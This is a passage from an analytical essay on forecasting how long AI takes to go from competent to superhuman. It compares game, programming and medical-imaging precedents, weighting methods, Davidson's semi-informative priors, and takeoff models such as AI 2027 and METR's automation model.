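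Image classification has a short crossing time mainly because the human standards were informal. People and programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median score was 81 per cent. The crossing starts in 2012, when a program passed that score. It ends in 2015, when a program with an error rate of 4.5 per cent overtook a single trained person, whose error rate was 5.1 per cent on 1,500 photographs. The standard error of the human figure is about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the program's lead. Few people label photographs as a hobby, so nobody knows how well the best people could do. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reported in 2023 that people still outperformed such programs in real use.

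Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives these results:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First program, 1996 | 88% | 84% |
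| Another program, 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 98% | 93% |
| Average eye doctor | 82% | 95% |

Johnson concludes that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates for those two levels are 20 years apart. The start date is also doubtful, because the 2007 program did worse than the 1996 one on both measures, which suggests that the earlier program was tested on easier photographs.

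The finish depends on which doctors and which program one compares. In a later study, Google's program was significantly more accurate than general eye doctors and about as accurate as retina specialists, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Retinal Physician describes a test of seven algorithms on photographs from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent, and most were no better than human graders. The best program may have matched specialists in 2016, but programs in general did not.

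Taking these figures at face value and leaving out only StarCraft gives seven crossing times: 2.6, 3, 5, 6, 20, 27 and 32 years. The median rises only from 5.5 to 6, but the average rises from about 10 to 14. Three of the seven crossings took at least 20 years, compared with one of four before. Chess then no longer looks like an exception, which weakens the case for discarding it.

### Choosing the rules before the cases

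Forecasters could make the choice less arbitrary by setting rules for admission before they look at any durations. Four features seem worth including, because there is a reason to expect each to affect either the length of a crossing or the accuracy of its dates:

1. *Measurability.* Someone has compared AI with people at both strong amateur and top-human level, at the same task and under similar conditions.
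2. *Method.* The system learns mainly from data, as general AI probably will, instead of following rules that programmers wrote.
3. *Feedback.* The system can find out during training whether it did well, as quickly and cheaply as general AI could for most of its work.
4. *Investment.* Developers spent heavily throughout the crossing, and not only at the end.

Measurability should decide whether a case gets onto the list at all. It excludes StarCraft, image classification, retinopathy and protein folding, as well as olympiad mathematics, where the record starts too high. Draughts passes, but only just. The other features describe how closely each remaining case resembles general AI:

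| Case | Learning from data | Automatic feedback | Heavy investment throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | little | available but little used | no |
| Chess | little | available but little used | no |
| Limit poker | self-play, without neural networks | yes | no |
| Go | yes, towards the end | yes | no |
| Programming | yes | yes | yes |
| General AI (expected) | yes | for some work only | yes |

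Programming is the only case that matches general AI on method and investment. A reference class that requires both features has one member and gives an estimate of 2.6 years. Without that requirement, the class has five members, with a median of six years and a range from 2.6 to 32. Both choices are defensible, so a forecaster who gives only one of these estimates hides the most important decision behind it.

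No case matches on feedback, and collecting more of the same kind of data would not fix that. Scores good enough to rank people against machines are usually good enough to train a machine. Requiring reliable dates therefore excludes most of the work that AI would find hardest to practise, such as running an organisation or deciding which research to pursue. Retinopathy comes closest to a match, because its scores depend on panels of experts, and progress there was slow. It is only one case, with poor dates, but it suggests that programming gives too short an estimate for work without automatic scoring.

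These rules, like any written in 2026, were written with the knowledge that chess was slow and programming was fast. The only clean test is to choose tasks before their crossing times exist. Two candidates are abstract puzzles and long computer tasks, at which General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's second study found the best models of late summer 2026 to be around the level of skilled generalists. Forecasters could register these and a few dozen others now, with a definition of the finish for each. Unfinished cases would have to stay on the register, because every case finished by 2030 would have taken four years or less.

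## How should the precedents be weighted?

Forecasters who agree on which precedents to count can still disagree about how to weight them. With the four well-measured cases, equal weights give a typical crossing time of about seven years, while weights that favour recent AI give three or four. Both estimates have very wide ranges, and most of the methods below differ more in their assumptions than in their precision.

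### Equal weights

Suppose four past crossings took 25, 6, 10 and 2 years. Their ordinary average is 10.75 years, but the 25-year case supplies more than half of the total. Logarithms avoid this, because they treat a doubling from 2 years to 4 the same as a doubling from 10 to 20. The calculation has four steps:

1. The base-10 logarithms of the times are 1.398, 0.778, 1.000 and 0.301.
2. Their average, *m*, is 0.869. Converting back, 10^0.869 is 7.4 years, the *centre* of the estimate.
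3. Their standard deviation, *s*, is 0.457.
4. A range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the next crossing is m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n), where *n* is the number of cases.

The 1 under the square root accounts for variation from case to case, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the centre. The multiplier *t* widens the range because the spread is estimated from so few cases. For four cases, *t* is 1.638, so the range is 0.869 ± 0.838, or roughly 1 to 51 years. Hundreds of cases with the same spread would narrow this only to about 2 to 29 years. Much of the width therefore comes from real differences between the cases, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

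The measured times are 27 years for chess, 6 for Go, 5 for limit poker and 2.6 for programming. They give a centre of 6.8 years and a range of 1.1–41 years. Adding draughts, at 32 years, raises the centre to 9.2 years and shifts the range to 1.5–59 years.

Even equal weights assume that general AI is no more like a language model than like a 1980s chess program. The method also assumes that the logarithms follow a bell-shaped curve, which four cases are too few to confirm, and that the cases are independent.

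### Weights by similarity

A forecaster who thinks some cases are more relevant can replace the plain average with a weighted one:

log of centre = w₁ log t₁ + w₂ log t₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose the 2-year case most resembles the new one, and the weights on the 25-, 6-, 10- and 2-year cases are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The centre falls from 7.4 years to 3.8. But the estimate now depends mostly on one case, and the *effective number of cases* shows by how much:

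effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

With these weights, the effective number of cases is 1/0.42, or 2.4 instead of four. Weighting changes the estimate but also makes it less certain, with a rough 80 per cent range based on 2.4 cases running from two months to nearly 90 years.

The hard part is choosing the weights. The online course notes *The outside view* quote Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, who wrote that finding the right class "involves both art and science". One way to limit the art is to start every case at the same weight and divide by a fixed number for each important feature on which it differs from general AI. Take two features, learning mainly from data and heavy investment throughout. Programming matches on both, Go lacks the early investment, and chess and limit poker match on neither. The measured times then give:

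| Divide by, for each difference | Weight on programming | Centre (years) | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.25 | 6.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Dividing by three gives almost exactly the weights in the example above, but nothing in the record shows whether three is a better choice than two or ten. The method assumes that these features affect how long a crossing takes and that the forecaster knows how strongly. The second assumption is much harder to defend.

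### Several classes side by side

A forecaster can avoid committing to one set of weights by comparing several reference classes. Kahneman suggested this in a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. Asked how to choose a reference class, he deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, who he thought would advise picking more than one and looking at the statistics of each. If the statistics roughly agree, the answer is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster needs to think harder.

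| Class | Members | Centre (years) | 80 per cent range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | chess, Go, draughts | 17 | 2.3 to 129 |
| Well-measured cases | chess, Go, limit poker, programming | 6.8 | 1.1 to 41 |
| Neural networks | Go, programming | 3.9 | 0.4 to 37 |
| Language models | programming | 2.6 | none, from a single case |

The centres of the four classes differ by a factor of more than six, so by Kahneman's test the forecaster needs to think further. Yet every range in the table includes all four centres. With so few members in each class, the centres could differ this much by chance.

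The approach usefully shows readers how the choice of class affects the answer. It works best when the classes are separate sources of evidence, but these aren't, because Go belongs to three of the four. Some agreement between them would therefore be automatic. The approach also lacks a procedure for when further thought fails to settle the matter.

### A hierarchical model

Flyvbjerg writes that reference class forecasting moves the forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widens the margin of error towards the spread of the class. A *hierarchical model* applies the same idea to the classes themselves. It moves each class's average towards those of the others, and moves it further when the classes turn out to be alike.

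Put chess, Go and limit poker in one class, and programming in another, to which general AI will also belong. Let σ be the spread of crossing times within a class and τ the spread between class averages, both on the logarithmic scale. There are two sources of evidence about the average for language models:

- Programming is a direct but noisy observation, with variance σ².
- The average of the three games is less noisy but comes from a different class, so its variance is σ²/3 + 2τ².

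The standard method weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The weight on programming is therefore

w = (σ²/3 + 2τ²) / (σ² + σ²/3 + 2τ²)

Equal weighting and relying on programming alone are the two extremes of a single model. If the classes don't differ, τ is zero and *w* is ¼, the same as equal weights. As the differences between classes grow, *w* approaches 1 and the weight on the games approaches zero.

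The data can be used to estimate how much weight programming should get relative to the games. The games have a centre of 9.3 years and programming took 2.6, a gap of 0.555 in logarithms. The spread among the games is 0.402. If the two classes were the same, the squared gap would average (4/3) × 0.402², or 0.215. The actual squared gap is 0.307. The excess of 0.092 is an estimate of 2τ², where τ is the spread between classes. This makes τ about 0.21 and gives programming a weight of 47 per cent. The centre is then 5.1 years, with a rough 80 per cent range of seven months to 42 years.

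This is the most principled of the four methods and would probably be the best with dozens of cases, but it is fragile with only four. The gap between the classes is only 1.2 times its standard error, so τ could easily be zero, which gives 6.8 years, or twice the estimate, which gives about 3.7. One example also isn't enough to estimate the spread among language-model crossings, so the model uses the spread among games. And the forecaster still has to sort the cases into classes before the calculation starts.

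### Cases that have not finished

All of these methods can include tasks on which AI is competent but not yet superhuman. We know only a minimum crossing time for such a task, so the calculation uses the probability that the crossing takes at least that long.

If we add a fifth task, still unfinished after 15 years, to the example of 25, 6, 10 and 2 years and keep the spread at 0.457, the centre that best fits all five is 9.8 years. If the true centre were 5 years, only 15 per cent of crossings would last at least 15 years. That share rises to 25 per cent with a centre of 7.4 years and 34 per cent with a centre of 9.8. A longer centre therefore fits the unfinished task better, but raising it too far would fit the four finished cases worse.

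| Treatment of the fifth task | Centre (years) |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 7.4 |
| Pretend it finished after 15 years | 8.5 |
| Count it as lasting at least 15 years | 9.8 |

The last row in effect counts the task as a crossing of about 30 years, the typical length of a crossing that has already lasted 15. A task unfinished for only one year would barely matter, moving the centre to 7.5, because almost every crossing lasts at least a year. Abstract puzzles and long computer tasks, where AI reached the level of skilled generalists only in 2026, would add almost nothing for the same reason.

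If the ring attack means that Go counts as unfinished after at least 13 years, instead of finished after six, the centre of the four measured cases rises from 6.8 years to 9.8. If every case has to meet the same strict standard, only limit poker is finished, at 12 years. Chess counts as at least 27 years, Go as at least 13 and programming as at least 2.6. The centre is then about 33 years, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed spread because only one case is finished.

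The calculation assumes that every crossing eventually finishes, but about 40 per cent of the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story never finished. A forecaster who thinks AI might stall below the best humans at some tasks should give that outcome its own probability, because a longer central estimate does not represent it well.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The best-known attempt to combine several reference classes for AI is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which addresses the different question of when AGI will arrive. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe about its arrival if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that AGI had not yet appeared.

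His starting point is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

If each year of research is an attempt, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the very first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that people at the 1956 conference where the field began should, by this rule, have expected AGI within ten years with 91 per cent probability. Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a *first-trial probability* of 1/N, taken from history. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is

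1 / (N + n/v)

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures change the estimate. Davidson mostly sets it to 1. With N = 300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI at some point in the next 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

Four reference classes inform the first-trial probability:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
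|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

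The first class contains 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and Davidson adjusts for the failures missing from such a list. The third class serves as a check, because if fields are pursuing ten such technologies and we expect fewer than 0.5 successes per decade, the chance for each can't be high. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least, and Davidson gives relevance more weight than data quality. He did not find a formula useful for combining the classes, and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with a best guess of 1/300. He thought that someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

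Davidson gives explicit weights to different definitions of an attempt at building AGI. An attempt could be a calendar year, a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI, or a 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest systems. The central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4, 8 and 15 per cent respectively. Davidson puts a weight of 30 per cent on each definition and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. The combined estimate is 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

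The adjustment of weights is the part of Davidson's method most worth borrowing. In one example, someone starts with equal confidence in first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100. The first implies only a 12 per cent chance of 64 failures in a row, while the second implies 61 per cent, so by 2020 the weights should have moved from 50–50 to 17–83.

The same procedure works for crossing times. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to board games, with a centre of 17 years, and language models, with a centre of 2.6 years, and a spread of 0.43 to both. If the next task takes four years, the weight on language models rises to 73 per cent. If it is instead still unfinished after four years, the weight on board games rises to 74 per cent. The starting weights matter less with each new case, but they still matter after a few cases.

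Critics have objected to almost every input. In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a reader denied that research has a clear-cut "first trial" and called the method useless. Davidson replies to such worries that the trials are only a device for producing a reasonable spread of dates, and that another device with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the inputs still depend on judgment. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, but Davidson was not sure what probabilities those would imply.

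More seriously, Davidson deliberately left AI's current capabilities out of the framework. Its central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent when updated for the absence of AGI by 2025, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to combine with evidence of such progress. A forecast of crossing times based on precedents alone has the same limitation.

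### What forecasting research supports

Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence that reference classes help. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested a training course for people who forecast world events. The course took less than an hour, and its first instruction was to find a reference class. Over four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of a control group.

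It is not clear that comparison classes caused the improvement. The course also taught several other techniques, and Chang and colleagues left later research to determine which ones worked. According to the course notes *Better forecasting*, some participants instead learned to think through scenarios, including best and worst cases, and improved about as much. Forecasters who reported more frequent use of comparison classes did better, but they reported this afterwards, by ticking boxes.

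Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, called that evidence "far from decisive" and looked at what forecasters had written. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' explanations from words such as "average", "last" and "year". Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, for example, one person speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted the date of the last launch. The best forecasters used comparison classes more often, but they also did more to weigh opposing arguments against each other. Both findings are correlations, and good forecasters may simply do more of everything that careful people do.

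Flyvbjerg describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. Another group was first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Their expectations were 20 per cent lower, but they were still overconfident. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review the method's use in large projects and find that questions remain about its validity and limits.

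Most of this research involves better data and shorter waits than a forecast about general AI. The tournament questions ran for between a few weeks and a little over a year, and many had long historical records to draw on. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. It covers slow-moving subjects, where change is rare, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, which suggests that knowledge of a subject can add something to base rates even over long periods.

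Averaging many people's forecasts has also done well in tournaments, because individual errors partly cancel. It helps much less when forecasters make the same errors. Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and people who all start from chess, Go and a few language-model results probably share most of their errors. Averaging opinions about the same four cases adds no new cases, so Flyvbjerg's advice to widen the range applies when the sample is small.

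### Guarding against motivated weights

A forecaster who chooses the weights freely can get any central estimate between 2.6 and 27 years from the four measured cases. Someone who already believes the gap is short will find reasons to give programming more weight, and those reasons may be good.

Forecasters can no longer set the weights before seeing the durations of the known cases, but there are partial substitutes. A forecaster could publish the rule for setting weights and keep to it when new cases arrive. Or someone who knows how the systems worked, but not how long they took to go from competent to superhuman, could score their similarity to general AI from descriptions with the dates removed.

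Leaving out one case at a time shows how far the answer depends on any of them. The table uses the measured times, with either equal weights or weights of 0.1 for chess, 0.2 for Go, 0.1 for limit poker and 0.6 for programming:

| Case left out | Centre with equal weights (years) | Centre with similarity weights (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Chess | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Go | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Limit poker | 7.5 | 4.1 |
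| Programming | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Chess and programming each move the central estimate by more than two years when all precedents have equal weight. With similarity weights, leaving out programming doubles the estimate. The figure of about four years therefore depends mostly on programming, so the dates for that task are worth checking with particular care.

A harder test is to predict each case from the ones that finished before it. Draughts, which finished first, has to be included here:

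| Case predicted | Actual time (years) | Equal weights on all earlier cases | Latest earlier case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (finished 2006) | 27 | 32 | 32 |
| Limit poker (2008) | 5 | 29 | 27 |
| Go (2017) | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Programming (2026) | 2.6 | 13 | 6 |

Weighting the earlier cases equally overestimated the time from competent to superhuman every time, typically by a factor of three. Using only the latest case was typically wrong by a factor of two. The ranges did better than the central estimates. An 80 per cent range based on the earlier cases would have missed limit poker but included Go and, just barely, programming.

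This gives some support to weighting recent cases more heavily, but there were only four predictions, and recent crossings could only make the list if they were short. Both rules also missed limit poker by a factor of more than five, because the record of draughts and chess gave no reason to expect that the next game would go so much faster.

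## Do these precedents apply to general AI?

Averages of past cases can predict the crossing time for general AI only if AI as a whole improves roughly as it did at chess, Go or programming. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2015 that it probably would. Critics reply that the differences between people may be tiny compared with the range of possible minds, and that a general system could take over the research that improves it, which no chess program did. Most published forecasts account for that feedback by estimating how long people alone would need for the research, then dividing by the expected speedup from AI.

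### Many skills at different times

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, pointed out that programs took about four decades to get from beginner to champion at chess and about two at backgammon. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually, and the clearest exceptions were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. General ability consists of many such skills, so if each improves gradually and at different times, general ability should improve gradually too. Grace also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

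Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a general system has to be good at every skill on a list, and that skill *i* reaches strong amateur level in year *sᵢ* and top-human level *cᵢ* years later. AI is competent at everything in the year of the latest *sᵢ*, and matches the best humans at everything in the year of the latest *sᵢ + cᵢ*. The time between those dates can't be shorter than the crossing time of the skill that became competent last. It also can't exceed the longest crossing time on the list. Here is an example with invented figures:

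| Skill | Competent | Crossing time | Matches the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2023 | 3 years | 2026 |
| Designing experiments | 2026 | 5 years | 2031 |
| Managing people | 2028 | 6 years | 2034 |

AI is competent at all three skills in 2028 and matches the best humans at all three in 2034, so the general crossing takes six years. Its length depends on the skills that start late, which are probably the ones that are hard to score, so the 2.6 years for programming may be an underestimate. But by 2028, AI has already matched the best programmers for two years. A general system that is only competent overall would therefore be superhuman at some things, much as current models are better at some tasks than others.

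The arithmetic takes each crossing time as given, but Grace listed reasons why these times might be shorter for general AI. Progress in board games may have come mainly from hardware, while general AI might also improve through better algorithms or more data. Human thinking may also benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Grace used the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence to estimate that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 Elo points at chess, while doubling a program's hardware adds 30 to 60. She called each correlation behind the 300-point estimate problematic.

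### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale of intelligence. If so, the hard part is building a mind that can do what any ordinary person can, and the process that produced it should soon produce one smarter than Einstein.

AI took a long time to cross the human range in games, which counts against this, because chess players with almost identical brains differ by 2,000 rating points. A reader of Grace's essay replied that chess ratings measure training as well as intelligence. If developers trained a language model on general text and then on British history, it would answer history questions much better after the second stage. AI in general might need 20 years of progress to match it without the extra training, but those 20 years would be weak evidence of how far apart a dull mind and a brilliant one are.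 The reader wanted to know how quickly AI would cross the human range if everyone had the same amount of special training, or none.

Nobody has measured whether these precedents apply to general AI, but language models are a better test than chess programs because they use a general method. On General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's dates and forecast, the best models take just under five years to go from the level of an average human to that of the top performer. That is about 7 per cent of the time since AI research began in 1956, so the human range looks narrow on the scale of AI's history. But five years is much longer than the weeks or months that Yudkowsky's picture might suggest. Special training still matters for these models, since companies made them good at programming and mathematics partly by having them practise those subjects.

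### Dividing by the speed-up

In the areas where AI went from competent to superhuman before language models, people did the research and used computers as tools. Deep Blue did not help IBM design a better chess machine. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, but people chose its network and training method. If AI does the research too, the same progress should take less time. How much less is uncertain, because experiments need computing power and training runs take weeks or months, whoever designs them.

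Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put numbers on this for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They divide the path into four milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster and in many copies.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
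- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company.
- *Artificial superintelligence* has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

For each step, they estimate how long people would take without AI's help and with a fixed stock of hardware. They also estimate how much AI at each milestone would speed up the work:

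| Step | Human-only time (80 per cent range) | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15 per cent chance of zero | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

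They got the calendar times from a simulation, but a short formula gives nearly the same answers. If *T* years of human work remain, and the speed-up grows smoothly from *a* to *b* as the work gets done, then

calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from coder to researcher, the formula gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.4 years. The 15 per cent chance that the step takes no time lowers the median to just over 0.3 years. For the two later steps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years.

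The four-year estimate comes from weighing several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. They give a 25 per cent chance that it will need only new training tasks, which would take people about two years to build, and a 30 per cent chance that it will need tasks that also require more computing power, which would take people about five years. The remaining 30 per cent is the chance of a scientific obstacle, which would also take about five years to overcome.

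*AI 2027* expected the first superhuman coder to have the research judgment of a below-average researcher at a leading AI company. The four years are therefore a rough crossing time for AI research, between the 2.6 years for programming and the five or six for limit poker and Go. *AI 2027* is consistent with the recent precedents on how much human work a crossing takes, but differs from them on how long that work will take once AI is doing it.

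The 19 years for the next step assume that every doubling of the total research effort improves AI by the same amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field needs ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build a system as good as the median researcher, and five more to match the best. Those five years multiply the total by 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

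15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years

If getting from the median to the best took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years (20 × 2² − 20). The range for this step is so wide because doubling that one guess triples the answer.

The speed-ups are just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They multiplied guesses about how much better a company could then use its computers, got a speed-up of 5.8, and settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher, but that felt too high to them, so they used 25, which matched two estimates based on surveys. One survey asked six AI safety researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. Another asked eight people how much faster a company would move if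 all its staff were as good as the best. A third asked five people how much 30 fast copies of every employee would speed up progress.

With speed-ups of 2 to 5 instead of 5 to 25, four years of human work would take 1.3 years instead of 0.4. The forecasting company FutureSearch also gave longer estimates, with medians of about half a year for the step from coder to researcher and a year for the next step. Kokotajlo and Lifland later warned that their forecast relies heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

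### Research taste

In December 2025, they and their colleagues published a replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which treats coding and *research taste* as separate skills. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, a company can write far more experiments than its computers can run, so faster progress depends on learning more from each one it runs.

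Better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste, but new ideas also get harder to find. Let *b* be the time that one doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and progress can run away without extra hardware. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take:

| *b* | Time for ten doublings |
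|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 26 years |

*AI 2027* had a median of 0.7, and the new model has 1.2. The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion, since *b* is below 1 in 38 per cent of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17 per cent. (These figures leave out growth in computing power and further gains in coding, both of which would speed things up.)

Most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project based that estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on various past measures. The precedents therefore help determine the strength of the feedback, even in a model meant to go beyond them. If those measures are unrepresentative, because people mostly measure tasks that are easy to score, the estimate for research taste will be wrong.

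With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30 and 60 per cent by judgment, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips and builds factories.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected to the model's complexity in a research note of February 2026. It has 33 adjustable numbers, and changing just one of them, which determines whether longer coding tasks get easier or harder for AI to master, could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* offers an alternative with eight. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in negligible time and people do the rest, then labour speeds up by

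1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. The note's median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032, which suggests that the forecast of rapid automation doesn't depend on the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. But the alternative model leaves out research taste, so it can't show how fast AI would improve after overtaking human researchers.

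### Automated tasks and repeated gaps

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is closer to Grace's picture. It divides AI hardware and software research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. Automating more tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks.

Davidson put four factors of ten between 20 per cent and full automation. They would have taken eight years at the speed assumed in 2023, but would take 3.3 years at the more recent rate of 1.2 factors of ten a year, without any further speed-up from AI. The main uncertainty is now whether four is the right number, because Davidson estimated it before AI could do anything like 20 per cent of such tasks.

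Redwood Research suggests measuring the distance directly by watching AI overtake a company's own staff. Suppose AI takes two years, at the ordinary rate of progress, to go from the level of the median employee to that of the few best researchers, and can then fully automate the work. If automation produces five years of ordinary progress in the following year, AI should move 5/2 = 2.5 times that gap beyond the best humans. The essay puts the median employee 1.5 SD above the profession's average and the best few 4.5 SD above it, so the gap is 3 SD and AI would move 7.5 SD beyond the best. The essay's other method, based on effective compute, gives 7.2 SD.

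The size of the gap has to be adjusted for any speed-up in progress before full automation. If AI goes from median to best in one year, but AI itself tripled the rate of progress during that year, the gap equals three years of ordinary progress. Five more years of progress at the ordinary rate would then add only 1.7 gaps. Treating the gap as one ordinary year would count the speed-up twice.

This method uses the closest possible precedent, because AI research is the task whose pace the forecaster wants to predict. But nobody can apply it with confidence until AI has almost matched the best researchers. It also assumes that as AI improves, its mix of skills will match that of progressively better human researchers. A system that codes like the best engineer but chooses experiments like an ordinary one, for example, would have no single rank among a company's employees.

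### What experts expected earlier

AI specialists gave much slower forecasts in a survey in 2012 and 2013. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked them how soon after human-level AI there would be machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty.

If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell-shaped curve, those two answers imply a median of about 12 years and a 16 per cent chance within three. Lifland's 60 per cent within three years is nearly four times as high, even though he counts from coding automation, which would probably come before human-level AI. The respondents answered before AlphaGo and language models, so their figures reflect earlier opinion more than they provide evidence about the present. Such surveys are also sensitive to wording. The AI Futures Project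 notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on feedback, mostly from Anthropic. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but more than 90 per cent of it was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

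Anthropic got these figures by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. Because Anthropic used its own product to grade that product, it could easily be wrong about the level of automation. The change since February is harder to dismiss, unless the ratings became more generous over those six months.

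Extrapolating from two dates is unreliable. If the share of the work that Claude leads keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will reach 90 per cent in early 2027.

Claude's share of the work is also not a measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

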